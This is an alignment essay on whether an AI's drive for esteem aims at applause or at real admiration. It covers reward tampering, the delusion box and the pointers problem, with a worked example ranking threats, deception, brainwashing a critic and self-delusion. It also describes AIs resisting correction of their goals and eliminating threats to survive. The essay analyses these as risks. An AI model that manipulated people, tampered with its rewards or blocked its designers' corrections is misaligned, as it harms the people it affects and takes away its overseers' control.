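### Why both the words and the source might matter

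Perhaps people respond to kind words at once and think about the source more slowly. The subtitle of Chan and Sengupta's paper, "a dual attitudes perspective", suggests a similar explanation. The brain circuit that Byrnes proposes also fits, because in it a pleasant impression can survive the knowledge that it is false. The difference in speed would also explain why Wenger's participants preferred the AI's words when they read them but tended to pick the human deck when they had to decide. If so, the AI label should matter less when people have no time to think, though none of these experiments tested that.

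Alternatively, people may treat the AI as a mind, at least while they are talking to it. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people generally see AI as unable to feel or care, but that studies conflict on whether its support leaves them unsatisfied. Wenger and colleagues found that people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. The more effort they saw in a reply, the more heard they felt, though this link was stronger for human replies. By "effort" they may only have meant that the answer was long and careful. But if they did imagine the AI taking trouble over them, their pleasure wouldn't show that they wanted only the signs of regard. They might want real regard and half believe that they had it.

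Another possibility is that people wanted comfort and got it. Someone who has just lost her job may feel better after hearing that it wasn't her fault, whether or not the speaker thinks well of her. The three-week study offers some support for this. After weeks of hearing that they were right, people rated themselves no more favourably against the average person than the neutral group did. If they had taken the AI's approval as a judgment of their merits, their opinion of themselves should have risen. But a person can enjoy being admired without becoming more conceited, so this is only weak evidence.

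The label experiments rule out the simplest version of the comfort explanation, in which only the words matter. They don't show whether people missed being esteemed or being cared for, since a machine might seem incapable of either. They also don't distinguish a quick response to words from a half-belief in the machine's mind, because both predict that people will enjoy an AI's reply, but less than the same reply from a person. Researchers could help distinguish the two by asking people how much the AI can feel and checking whether those who answer "nothing at all" still enjoy its praise. The sycophancy studies don't distinguish them either, because an AI that agrees with everything you say may also seem to have a better mind.

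### How far this applies to an AI that wants esteem

Most of these experiments measured how understood or supported people felt, which is different from how admired they felt. A friend may understand why you failed an exam without thinking any better of you. The esteem-support ratings come closer to measuring admiration, but they mix recognition of someone's strengths with validation of their feelings. Fujiwara's students did receive praise for an achievement, but it was a small one, finding a letter T.

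The experiments also can't show whether people want real regard or want to believe they have it. Rubin and colleagues told some participants that a human had written to them, and those participants were content even though no human had. Like Kagan's deceived businessman, they didn't know what was missing, so their contentment is consistent with either desire.

An AI also might not share people's preference for words from a person, and even if it did, the preference would offer limited protection. Suppose the AI valued imitation regard nine-tenths as much as real regard, as Zhao's scores might suggest if read very literally. It would switch to imitations as soon as they took more than a tenth less effort to produce.

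People in these experiments had almost no power over the sources of their praise. They couldn't frighten the person who wrote to them, rewire a critic, or erase their own memory of which deck they had chosen. At most, they could choose whom to hear from next. When Ibrahim and colleagues let participants choose among three AIs, most picked the one that agreed with them.

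## Why a record of approval cannot settle what the drive is about

Most people in the last sycophancy study chose the AI that agreed with them, but their choices didn't show whether they wanted agreement or an independent opinion that happened to be favourable. An AI's training leaves the same doubt about its drive for esteem. If people praised the AI exactly when they thought well of it, the record of their praise fits a drive for praise and a drive for good opinion equally well.

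### Two goals with one history

Let *A* be how much an audience admires the AI after a talk, and *S* the strength of the signals the AI receives, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A signal-based drive is a goal of the form *U*(*S*), and an attitude-based drive is a goal of the form *U*(*A*). *U* is the same function in both cases, and its value rises as its input rises.

Suppose that throughout training audiences clap exactly as much as they admire, so that *S* = *A* after every talk. Then *U*(*S*) = *U*(*A*), and both goals explain the rewards equally well. The AI would also act the same way under either goal. If a careful talk leads to 0.8 and a careless one to 0.3, it would prefer the careful talk in both cases. More talks under the same conditions wouldn't help to tell the goals apart.

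The goals favor different actions only when the AI can change *S* without a matching change in *A*. Suppose it can now threaten its listeners, so that their applause (*S*) is 1 while their admiration (*A*) falls to 0.1. *U*(*S*) ranks the threat above the careful talk, and *U*(*A*) ranks it below even the careless one. We can't tell from the training record which ranking the AI will follow, because it never had this option before.

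Real applause doesn't track admiration this closely. An audience might admire a talk but clap feebly because people are in a hurry to leave. If such accidents are unrelated to what the AI does, and *U* simply counts applause or admiration, the two goals still favour the same talks on average. But the microphone measures only *S*, so the record of rewards fits *U*(*S*) exactly and *U*(*A*) only roughly. Training still might not produce the signal-based drive, because a learned goal need not copy the reward function.

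Designers could try to distinguish a drive for admiration from a drive for clapping by paying an audience to clap at a dull talk, then giving the AI a low reward because the listeners were bored. This would count against a drive for clapping. But the designers need some way to learn that the listeners were bored, perhaps an anonymous survey, and a drive for good survey results would fit the new record just as well. They could check the survey against something else, and each check would make the remaining signal harder to fake. Still, they can only base rewards on what they can observe, so some goal about those observations will always fit the rewards at least as well as a goal about people's opinions.

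Inferring the drive's aim from the AI's behaviour runs into a similar problem. Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, notes that decision theorists can often deduce a unique utility function from an agent's choices, but only if the agent makes unrealistically many of them. One well-known theorem requires preferences over every possible way of matching outcomes to circumstances, including many that make no sense. Demski also cites Stuart Armstrong's result that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. For example, an AI that pursues applause skilfully behaves just like one that hates applause and always picks the worst way of avoiding it. People dismiss the second explanation because they already know a lot about how other people think. Armstrong proposes giving machines similar assumptions about people, but those assumptions might mislead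 us about an AI.

### Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiles

Two writers argued over a version of this problem in the 2000s, with happiness in place of admiration. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behaviour that produced it.

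Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, objected that "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine too. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that he loves the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but his model of the world never leads him to think of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He expected an intelligent machine to develop in the same way, by connecting simple rewards to a rich model of the people involved, as a baby does with its mother.

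Hibbard's example shows that someone can enjoy a signal and still care about the person behind it, but it doesn't show that an AI would. Another learner could have the same pleasant conversations and come to want the sound. Hibbard may also have had help from innate circuits of the kind Byrnes proposes.

By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to smiley faces, and Yudkowsky asked in a draft book chapter whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of them. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one. In an email that June, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build recognition better than a human's, which "will certainly not be fooled."

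Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that telling two things apart is different from deciding how to classify them. A trivial program can distinguish a smiley from a photograph of a face by comparing pixels, but neither picture comes labelled as a smile or a non-smile. If the training examples are three human smiles marked positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked negative, a rule that accepts molecular smileys fits them as well as a rule that rejects them. Yudkowsky also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network that US Army researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed the researchers' own tests, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

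Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe how an audience received a talk, such as whether people clapped and whether anyone had paid them. That allows 1,024 combinations. If training marks 1,000 of them as admiration or not, there are about 17 million ways to mark the other 24, and each gives a different rule that fits all the training examples. Most of these rules would be so complicated that an AI would be unlikely to learn them. But which of the simpler ones it learned would depend on how it generalised as well as on the examples.

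Hibbard gave his fullest answer ten days after his first email, in another message with the same title (2006). He accepted that classification was the issue, but argued that people understand one another because they agree very widely about how to classify things. He said an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do, and everyone agrees that a molecular smiley is not a human being. He looks right on this narrow point, since AI systems trained on huge quantities of human writing and pictures can easily explain that a smiley isn't a happy person.

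People have only reached agreement about cases they have had to consider. Yudkowsky gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose severe brain damage led to a public dispute over her life support. An AI couldn't learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody there was on life support. Similarly, no audience has ever included a critic whose brain an AI had rewired to adore it, and people who agree about every ordinary audience might disagree about whether the critic's adoration should count.

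Yudkowsky also had an objection that would apply even if the AI classified smiles perfectly. An AI that wanted smiles would appear to work well while it was weak and could get them only by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. In the lecture hall, an AI that never mistakes a recording for applause, and accepts only real clapping by real people, may have an excellent concept of *S* and still not care about *A*. Hibbard's confidence in the AI's intelligence is a reason to expect it to recognize real applause, but not to expect it to care about *A*. An AI that wanted smiles and understood how they differ from happiness would know that it could get them without making anyone happy.

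Hibbard had changed his design by then. In a 2004 version, one set of processes would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. Another set would learn how to behave, reinforced by the happiness that the first set recognised. He told Yudkowsky that he repudiated hard-wired recognition. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could imitate people's agreement too, and that it might mass-produce things resembling programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The survey in the lecture hall has the same weakness.

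### Rating a modelled world instead of a signal

An AI might avoid some of these problems if it rated outcomes by what it thinks is happening in the world, rather than by the rewards it receives. Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. Turner would object that a system trained by reinforcement need not have that goal. Dewey proposes an agent that plans by using its own utility function to rate the futures it predicts. If it considers seizing the button that delivers its rewards, it doesn't count the extra rewards in the plan's favour, because its present utility function is not about rewards. Demski calls the temptation to seize the button the "easy problem" of wireheading, and regards this design as a solution.

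The agent still needs the right utility function. Dewey also describes agents that don't yet know theirs and assign a probability to each of several candidates. Their designers specify what counts as evidence for each one. Suppose an AI starts by giving *U*(*S*) and *U*(*A*) a probability of 50% each, and its designers tell it to treat its record of applause as evidence. If *S* = *A* throughout, both will still be at 50% after a thousand talks because the record fits both equally well, just as a frightened courtier's praise left Hiero's estimate unchanged.

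Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, worked out how a goal could be about something the agent never observes. He was responding partly to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argued that an agent that maximises observed reward would use it. Suppose such an agent averages a reward of 0.8 without the box, could get 1 with it, and is 90% sure that the box exists. Its expected reward from trying the box is at least 0.9, compared with at most 0.82 from ignoring it, even assuming a perfect score if there is no box.

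Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It uses its history of actions and observations to infer a model of its environment, and then it calculates utility from the states of that model:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*(*h*, *z*)

*h* is the history, *q* is the learned model, and *z* is one possible course of events in that model, including events the AI can't see. The sum runs over every such course, weighted by its probability. Suppose admiration is worth 1 to the AI and its absence 0. If the AI hears applause and concludes there is a 90% chance that the audience admires it, the outcome is worth 0.9. If it plans to play a recording of applause to itself, it knows that the recording is no evidence of anyone's opinion, so the plan adds no value.

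To show that this can work, Hibbard designed a tiny world with three yes-or-no variables that move through a cycle of seven states, with a 1% chance of a random disturbance at each step. The agent observes only two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly names the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to keep track of a seven-step cycle, so the agent can infer that a hidden variable exists. Hibbard proves that the agent won't overwrite its observations, because that would make its guesses worse. The random disturbances are essential because without them, an agent that had learned the cycle would no longer need to look.

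This agent's goal is unusual because it scores points for being right. An AI that wanted admiration wouldn't gain any by correctly guessing that people despised it. Hibbard's agent also can't affect the hidden variable, whereas an AI can affect what people think, fairly or unfairly. Hibbard presents his examples as a demonstration, not as a proof about agents in general.

The toy agent's utility function identifies its target as the variable the agent does not observe, which works because there is only one such variable. Hibbard grants that in other worlds a description might match nothing in the agent's model, or several things. He lists people's happiness and companies' reputations among the targets designers might specify, but he assumes that some algorithm will match the specification to the right part of the model. He doesn't explain how it would do this, though doing it is most of the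 problem when the target is admiration.

### What "admires me" would refer to

John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, considers this kind of matching the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI. He claims that human values are about latent variables in people's models of the world. For example, we care whether a smiling person is happy or has a face fixed in a grin. We may also hope that someone who went missing ten years ago has had a good life, though we may never find out.

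Wentworth illustrates the danger with an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. Some of the worlds contain a genocide that the pictures rarely show. The AI could conclude that people object to seeing mass graves in the news, and choose worlds where the killing goes unreported. An AI trained in a similar way could conclude that people mind an audience's contempt only when they can see it.

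But latent variables belong to someone's model, and may match nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy, if there are no ghosts. The person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to *believe* that they are, but nothing outside the person's model corresponds to ghosts. A designer who wants an AI to care about real admiration has to connect their own concept of admiration to something in the AI's model, and then to something in people's heads.

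The designer would first have to find the right quantity inside the AI. The AI's model might have separate quantities for whether a listener thinks the talk was good, whether she likes the AI, whether she is about to clap, and whether she will tell the designers that she was impressed. In ordinary audiences these rise and fall together, so a search for whatever goes up with applause would find them all. Searching for the cause of the praise is better, but at Hiero's court the cause was often fear. Turner and Byrnes describe a similar obstacle for genes, which have to connect a reward to concepts that a brain hasn't learned yet.

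Even if the designer found the right quantity, the AI might later replace it. Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that understood all these problems might have no single variable for depression. If people asked it to cure their depression, it would have to work out what their request referred to in its own model.

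Admiration could likewise turn out to be several separate attitudes. When we say a student admires a physicist, we may mean she thinks the physicist's work is excellent, pays close attention to what the physicist says, feels warmly towards her and wants to be like her. An AI that learned enough neuroscience might predict people better by modelling each of these attitudes separately. Its drive would then have to attach to some combination of them. Ordinary audiences wouldn't determine which combination, because their members usually have all of these attitudes or few of them. If the drive attached mainly to warmth, the AI could satisfy it by making people feel warmly towards it, whatever they thought of its work.

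Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and looking for the most faithful translation between them. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, because there may be no good translation, and the AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the best bad one. Demski would ask whether, by people's own standards, the AI's estimates track the truth about what they care about. We might trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for work on depression over ourselves to judge how depressed someone is. People could likewise come to trust an AI's judgement of who admires whom. But they would need reason to believe that its estimates agree with the facts and not just with their own estimates, because an AI could make people's estimates agree with its own by fooling them.

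The designers could also give the AI a short description of its goal, such as "whatever people mean by admiration", and leave it to learn the rest. Demski calls this a compressed pointer. Designers then don't have to write a complete theory of admiration, but the AI has a reason to interfere with what people mean. If it persuaded everyone that clapping *is* admiration, its goal would become much easier to reach. This is a form of what Demski, in an earlier post on "stable pointers to value", called the hard problem of wireheading, in which an AI tampers with people's values rather than with its own rewards (the easy problem). Dewey's design doesn't prevent this, because the AI rates its plans by a utility function that depends on people it can change.

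### Getting the AI to report what it knows

An AI that models its listeners well may know whether they admire it even when no human observer can tell. If designers could get it to report this truthfully, they would have a much better way to check what its drive was about. The Alignment Research Center named the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the AI might know about the theft even though the people don't.

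Suppose the designers train part of the AI to answer questions about the diamond, and reward the answers they judge correct. That part might learn to report what the AI's model represents as true, or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answers unless something has fooled the people, and in those cases the designers don't know which answer to reward.

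Asking the AI "Does this audience admire you?" raises the same difficulty. An AI that reports the listeners' real opinions bases its answer on *A*, while one that reports what the designers would conclude from the applause bases its answer on what people infer from *S*. The two give the same answer for every audience the designers can judge correctly. This doubt, however, is about what the AI reports, not what it wants. An AI with a signal-based drive could truthfully report that everyone in the hall despised it and still enjoy the applause.

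A solution would still help, because designers could then base the AI's reward on its honest estimate of people's opinions instead of on what a microphone picks up. But the estimate would itself become a signal, and a drive to produce high estimates would fit the new rewards perfectly. The designers would need another reason to think that the AI cared about the opinions themselves.

### Whether admiration is a natural category

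This may make the problem sound harder than it is. Admirers have a great deal in common with one another, but share little with molecular smileys or paid clappers apart from the signal. Any system that understood people well might therefore have a concept of admiration, and might find admiration a more obvious thing to care about than an odd collection of noises and ratings.

Wentworth himself thinks that some human concepts correspond to real patterns in the world. An alien with a very different model could still notice that trees resemble one another, and that examining one reveals something about the others. The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same high-level concepts because those concepts are useful for prediction. Wentworth discussed a research plan built on this idea in a 2022 interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*.

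Admiration is a good candidate for a hidden variable that an AI would learn. Suppose an AI has to predict whether a listener will clap, praise the talk, rate it highly, come back next week and recommend it to a friend. Connecting every pair of these behaviours directly takes ten links, but one hidden variable for the listener's opinion could explain them all with five. The variable would also help the AI predict what happens when circumstances change. If a tyrant falls, the courtiers who admired him will go on praising him and those who were only frightened will stop, so predicting what each courtier will do requires knowing whether he admired the tyrant.

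This is a reasonable answer to the worry that an AI might have no concept of admiration. If the concept is natural enough, designers are more likely to find it in the AI's model, and it is more likely to survive when the model improves. The concept of depression is a reason not to be too confident, since people found it useful long before anyone asked whether it named a single thing.

But an AI with a signal-based drive would need the concept of admiration too. To get as much applause as possible, it would have to know who already admired it, who could come to admire it, and who would clap only if threatened. Con artists, similarly, understand trust very well and use that understanding to get money. If an AI's designers found a detailed and accurate concept of admiration inside it, they would therefore learn very little about whether it wanted to be admired.

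Applause is also a natural category, because it sounds much the same in any hall, is easy to recognise, and predicts the end of a talk. A preference for natural concepts would count against a strange mixture of clapping and molecular smileys, but it wouldn't obviously favour opinion over applause. Experiments could help show whether training tends to favour one of them.

The argument from natural categories is even weaker for an earned-esteem drive. An AI could learn to distinguish admirers from flatterers just by predicting what each will do. But whether an admirer knew enough about the AI, or whether her teachers had implanted her admiration, depends partly on standards that people disagree about. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends on our values in this way. An AI could predict people's behaviour very well, including what they would say about the rewired critic,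 without treating her admiration as worth any less.

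## What each version of the drive would lead a powerful agent to do

Even if nobody can tell from an AI's training record which esteem drive it has, we can work out what each drive would lead it to do once it could threaten, deceive, rewire or replace its listeners. Several of these actions resemble reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing what its designers wanted to encourage.

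### Tampering with the reward function and with its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, for example by rewriting its code so that every outcome gets the highest score. Or it can corrupt the information that goes into the function. A self-driving car, for instance, might stop driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it seem to have arrived.

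Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a small grid world in which the designers want an agent to collect diamonds. In one version, the reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The agent can visit a user who corrects the mistake, but it can also step on tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives sets both to +1 and collects everything. In another version, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows. The agent does best by covering its view with fake diamonds, which the researchers compare to little pictures taped to the lens.

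The lecturing AI could tamper with its reward by rewriting the code that scores its talks so that silence earned full marks, or by playing a recording of applause into the microphone. If it instead filled its talks with easy jokes because they got more applause than the mathematics, it would be exploiting a badly chosen reward without tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call gaming.

An invented audience fits the taxonomy easily, since simulated clapping is a corrupted input. Frightened listeners are a little harder to place because they really do clap, and the microphone accurately reports it. But Everitt and colleagues define this kind of tampering by how the inputs relate to whatever matters for the task. Putting a photograph in front of a camera is tampering, even though the camera accurately shows the photograph. Frightening listeners is tampering in the same way, because their clapping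 no longer indicates a good opinion.

Whether deceiving an audience counts as tampering depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted people to think well of the AI, the applause for a stolen proof is accurate evidence that they do. If they wanted good mathematics and were using applause as evidence of it, the AI has corrupted their evidence.

The rewired critic raises the same question, and she may also belong in the other category. If the designers use her ratings to update the reward function, altering her opinions changes the function itself, which Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering. As a possible everyday example, they cite Stuart Russell's suggestion that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more likes. They would count this as tampering if it happens and the algorithm's task is to provide useful content, even though the users really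 do press the like button.

More generally, the taxonomy fits an esteem drive imperfectly because tampering is interference with a reward process, judged by what the designers intended, and an AI's drive may have little to do with that process or those intentions. After training ends, there may be no reward left to tamper with. An AI with a signal-based drive could still play itself recordings of applause, and to predict that, we need to know what the AI wants.

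### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask how four idealised agents would treat a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box, which runs a program the agent writes.

They argue that three of the four agents would use the box. The reinforcement learner would use it by the time its confidence that the box exists passed 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is its average reward without the box. If *r* were 0.62, for example, it would use the box by the time it was about 72% sure. An agent with a goal defined by its observations, such as seeing a standing ovation, would program the ovation instead of writing a talk, because it values reaching its goal sooner. An agent that wanted to make correct predictions would feed itself something perfectly predictable.

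The exception is an agent that wants knowledge. It gains little from the box because it would see only what it had programmed the box to show.

An AI with a signal-based drive would be much like the agent that wants to see an ovation. But none of the four agents has a goal about what other people really think, so the result doesn't show that every esteem drive would lead an AI into the box. The knowledge-seeking agent comes closest, since it would want to find out whether people admired it, but it wouldn't mind if they didn't.

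An AI absorbed in fake applause might not leave people alone. Ring and Orseau consider a reinforcement learner that can always give itself the maximum reward, in a world that can also rewrite the agent's code. The only thing this agent can lose is the code that keeps giving it that reward. In a simplified case, they argue that the best such agent behaves exactly like an agent that wants only to survive. It can still observe the world accurately, because it can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations intact. They suggest that it might first look for safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

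These agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau support many of their claims about them with arguments rather than rigorous proofs. But the reasoning still applies to an AI that has replaced its audience, which would no longer need people's applause but would still have a motive to stop them from switching it off.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI is about to lecture to a critic and can do so in six ways. The numbers in this example are invented. The critic will applaud with probability 0.9 if she admires the AI, and with probability 0.2, out of politeness, if she doesn't. Before the lecture, there is a 0.30 chance that she admires the AI for its earlier work.

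A good, honest talk would raise the chance that the listener admires the AI from 0.30 to 0.60. Lying about its achievements would raise it to 0.85, and rewiring her brain would raise it to 0.98. Threats would lower it to 0.10. The AI could also give its talk to simulated listeners, or edit its own memory so that it became certain of her admiration. Neither would change her opinion, so the chance would stay at 0.30.

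If *a* is the chance that she admires the AI, and she is free to clap or not, the chance of applause is

0.9 × *a* + 0.2 × (1 − *a*)

The probability of applause is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62 for the honest talk, 0.765 + 0.03 = 0.795 for lying, 0.882 + 0.004 = 0.886 for rewiring, and 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 for self-delusion. The formula doesn't apply to the other two strategies, because under threat the critic claps with probability 0.99 whatever she thinks, and the simulated listeners always clap.

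After the honest talk, applause would raise the AI's confidence that she admires it to 0.54/0.62, or about 87%, and silence would lower that confidence to 0.06/0.38, or about 16%. Weighted by how likely applause and silence are, these average 60%, the same as the actual chance that she admires it. The average confidence matches the actual chance under any strategy that leaves the AI reasoning accurately, so only self-delusion can make its expected confidence higher than the facts justify.

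| Strategy | Applause | AI's confidence | Real admiration | Informed, unforced admiration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earn it | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| Deceive her | 0.795 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Threaten her | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Alter her mind | 0.886 | 0.98 | **0.98** | 0 |
| Invent an audience | **1.00** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delude itself | 0.41 | **1.00** | 0.30 | 0.30 |

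An AI that wants applause would do best to simulate an audience. Threatening real people would work almost as well. Its remaining options, from best to worst, would be altering a critic's mind, deceiving her, earning her admiration and deluding itself. If the AI couldn't simulate an audience, it would threaten real people instead.

An AI that wants to believe it is admired would delude itself by editing its memory. Its next choices, in order, would be altering the critic's mind, deceiving her and earning her admiration. Inventing an audience and making threats would rank last. Self-delusion ranks only a little above altering the critic's mind, which would be slightly better if the memory edit had a 3% chance of failing and leaving the AI's confidence that it is admired at 0.30.

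An AI that wants the critic's real admiration would most prefer to alter her mind, then to deceive her, then to earn her admiration. Inventing an audience and deluding itself tie for fourth, and threats rank last. So a drive for real admiration would lead the AI to avoid the strategies that look most like cheating and choose the one that many people would find most frightening. In Max Harms's novel *Crystal Society*, an AI called Face tries to maximise how much humans worship it. Face illustrates a goal that is about people's actual attitudes but leaves open how the AI may produce them, though a novel isn't evidence about real machines.

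The honest talk ranks first only under an earned-esteem drive. Inventing an audience and self-delusion each score 0.30, because neither changes any admiration the critic already had. Threats score 0.10, which is the chance that she knows about the threats and still admires the AI for its work. The example has no column for praiseworthiness because the numbers are about what the critic thinks, not whether the talk deserves praise.

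### What the result depends on

Deception scores zero in the table because the definition of earned esteem excludes admiration that came from a lie, even if the truth would have been enough to win it. The critic had a 0.60 chance of admiring the AI after an honest talk. If the definition instead included admiration that an honest talk would also have won, deception could score as much as 0.60 and tie with honesty. The AI might then lie whenever lying was less work.

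The ranking for real admiration also assumes that honest work is much less reliable than rewiring. An AI that could rewire a brain might also give extremely good lectures. If an honest talk had a 0.99 chance of winning the critic over, it would beat rewiring even for an AI that didn't care how her admiration arose. Simonides made this hopeful point to Hiero. But some people would be hard to win over honestly, perhaps because they dislike AI on principle, and such an AI would have most reason to alter them. If the AI wanted applause, even better lectures would be less reliable than the simulated listeners, who always clap, because a 0.99 chance of admiration gives only a 0.893 chance of applause.

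Effort can also reverse the rankings. Suppose the AI subtracts the effort each strategy takes, measured on the same scale as the admiration it brings. Altering the critic's mind beats the honest talk by 0.38 and deception beats it by 0.25, so the honest talk ranks first if the extra effort those strategies take exceeds these margins. For a human lecturer it usually would. Brain surgery on a critic is expensive, and most lecturers would also mind doing it, which counts against it too. The example assumes that the AI cares only about esteem. If it also cared about the critic's welfare, that could easily outweigh the 0.38 advantage of altering the critic's mind.

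The risk of exposure deters deception most when the AI has a reputation to lose. Suppose the critic will stop admiring the AI if she catches it lying. Deception then yields fewer expected admirers than honesty once the chance of being caught passes about 29%, because 0.85 × 0.71 is about 0.60. Now suppose that nine other people already admire the AI and would also stop. The honest talk leaves it with an expected 9.60 admirers. Deception leaves it with an expected 9.85 if it isn't caught and none if it is, so a 2.6% chance of being caught is enough to make honesty better. With a million other admirers, a chance of about one in four million would be enough.

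A drive for real admiration may strongly discourage deception among people of roughly equal power. A famous scientist with that drive, for example, has a great deal to lose by faking a result. But the drive protects against deception only if someone could discover it and the discovery would change people's minds. Neither condition would hold for long if an AI had rewired all its admirers to go on adoring it whatever they learned.

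The risk of exposure also does little to deter the other bad strategies. An AI that wants applause loses nothing if people discover that its listeners are simulated, because the simulated listeners keep clapping. An AI that wants only to believe it is popular can plan to edit out the bad news. An AI that wants earned esteem, by contrast, gains nothing by lying even if nobody could ever discover the lie, so its honesty doesn't depend on the chance of getting caught.

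### Why an AI might refuse to delude itself

An AI that wanted the critic's actual admiration might seem likely to delude itself anyway, since afterwards it would be entirely satisfied.

Tomasik (2014) argues that whether an animal or machine would fake its rewards depends on when it evaluates the plan to do so. If an agent judges a plan by how it will rate the outcome afterwards, it can choose one that changes the rating, such as rewriting its code to report that everything is perfect. If it judges by its current goals, the same plan looks terrible, because it foresees that it would stop working towards them. Tomasik thinks this is also why people refuse the experience machine. The machine would make you believe that your family was happy, but you would no longer be there to look after them.

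In the worked example, the AI with the attitude-based drive would predict what the critic will really think after the memory edit. It would find that the chance of her admiration is still only 0.30 and prefer a strategy that scores higher.

Tomasik calls the argument speculative and says he has heard of AIs that did fake their own rewards. An AI could also delude itself by accident, through a bad update to its beliefs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* likewise recommends judging plans by the agent's current values, and grants that this requires an accurate model of the world. But an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

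An AI with a belief-based drive would still choose the memory edit. Such a drive is less dangerous in people, partly because they can't believe things at will. Tomasik notes that you can't make yourself believe that someone loves you, although people do manage their beliefs indirectly, for instance by choosing reassuring news sources. An AI that could edit its own memory would not have this limit.

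The argument also doesn't protect the critic. When the AI considers rewiring her, it again asks what she will think of it, and correctly predicts that she will adore it. Because the prediction is correct, the AI's present goals give it no reason to reject the plan. The AI won't let anyone make its own standards easier to satisfy, but it has no desire to preserve the critic's. An AI that is very good at avoiding self-deception may therefore be more dangerous to its audience than one willing to delude itself.

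The agent may also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agents that evaluate the future with their current reward function. Some take into account that a change to the reward function would change what they do later, so they have a reason to prevent it. In the grid world, such an agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks. Others plan as if their current reward function would always guide them. They neither seek nor avoid the correction, and they end up collecting diamonds as the designers intended.

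Suppose the lecturing AI's designers discover that an altered critic would satisfy its drive, and they want to replace that drive with one for earned esteem. If the AI takes the effects of the change into account, it can see that its future self would settle for a 0.60 chance of the critic's admiration when it could have had 0.98. Judged by its present drive, that is a loss, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. An AI that ignored those effects would let the designers make the change, but it would be just as willing to rewire the critic before they did.

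Everitt and colleagues need certain assumptions to show that these agents have no other reason to interfere with their reward functions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that changing it has no direct effect on the world. Otherwise, they point out, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it was inclined to cooperate. An esteem drive could easily violate this assumption, since people may admire an AI partly for what it wants. If they could inspect its motives and found its vanity contemptible, an AI that wanted their admiration would have a reason to replace the vanity with, for example, a love of teaching. That might be an improvement, but the AI would be choosing its new motive for how it looked. If people could see only some of its motives, it would need to change only those.

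### Whether good conduct depends on a chance of being caught

Byrnes discusses both brainwashing and detection in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, in a conversation between an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist begins from a theory popular in Byrnes's professional circles, that people generally do whatever will bring them the most prestige in the future, and deceive themselves about it because that helps. He thinks the theory explains less than its supporters believe, but describes a real and sometimes very important motive. He expects a superintelligence with that motive to turn people into "adoring fans".

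The optimist agrees that Approval Reward produces the desire to end up admired, but thinks pride can restrain it. The pessimist is not convinced by the cartoon character example, because some people write themselves into fan fiction so that the character can compliment them. The optimist says this is very uncommon.

So neither voice claims that a superintelligence that wanted only to be admired would leave people's minds alone. In the worked example, too, the AI with the attitude-based drive chooses to alter the critic. How far ahead the AI looks may also matter. Elsewhere in the *Notes*, Byrnes argues that an AI seeking immediate approval will flatter people, while one seeking their eventual approval will try to take over and brainwash them. Flattery works at once, and an AI that cares only about the next few minutes gains little from a long campaign to change what people admire.

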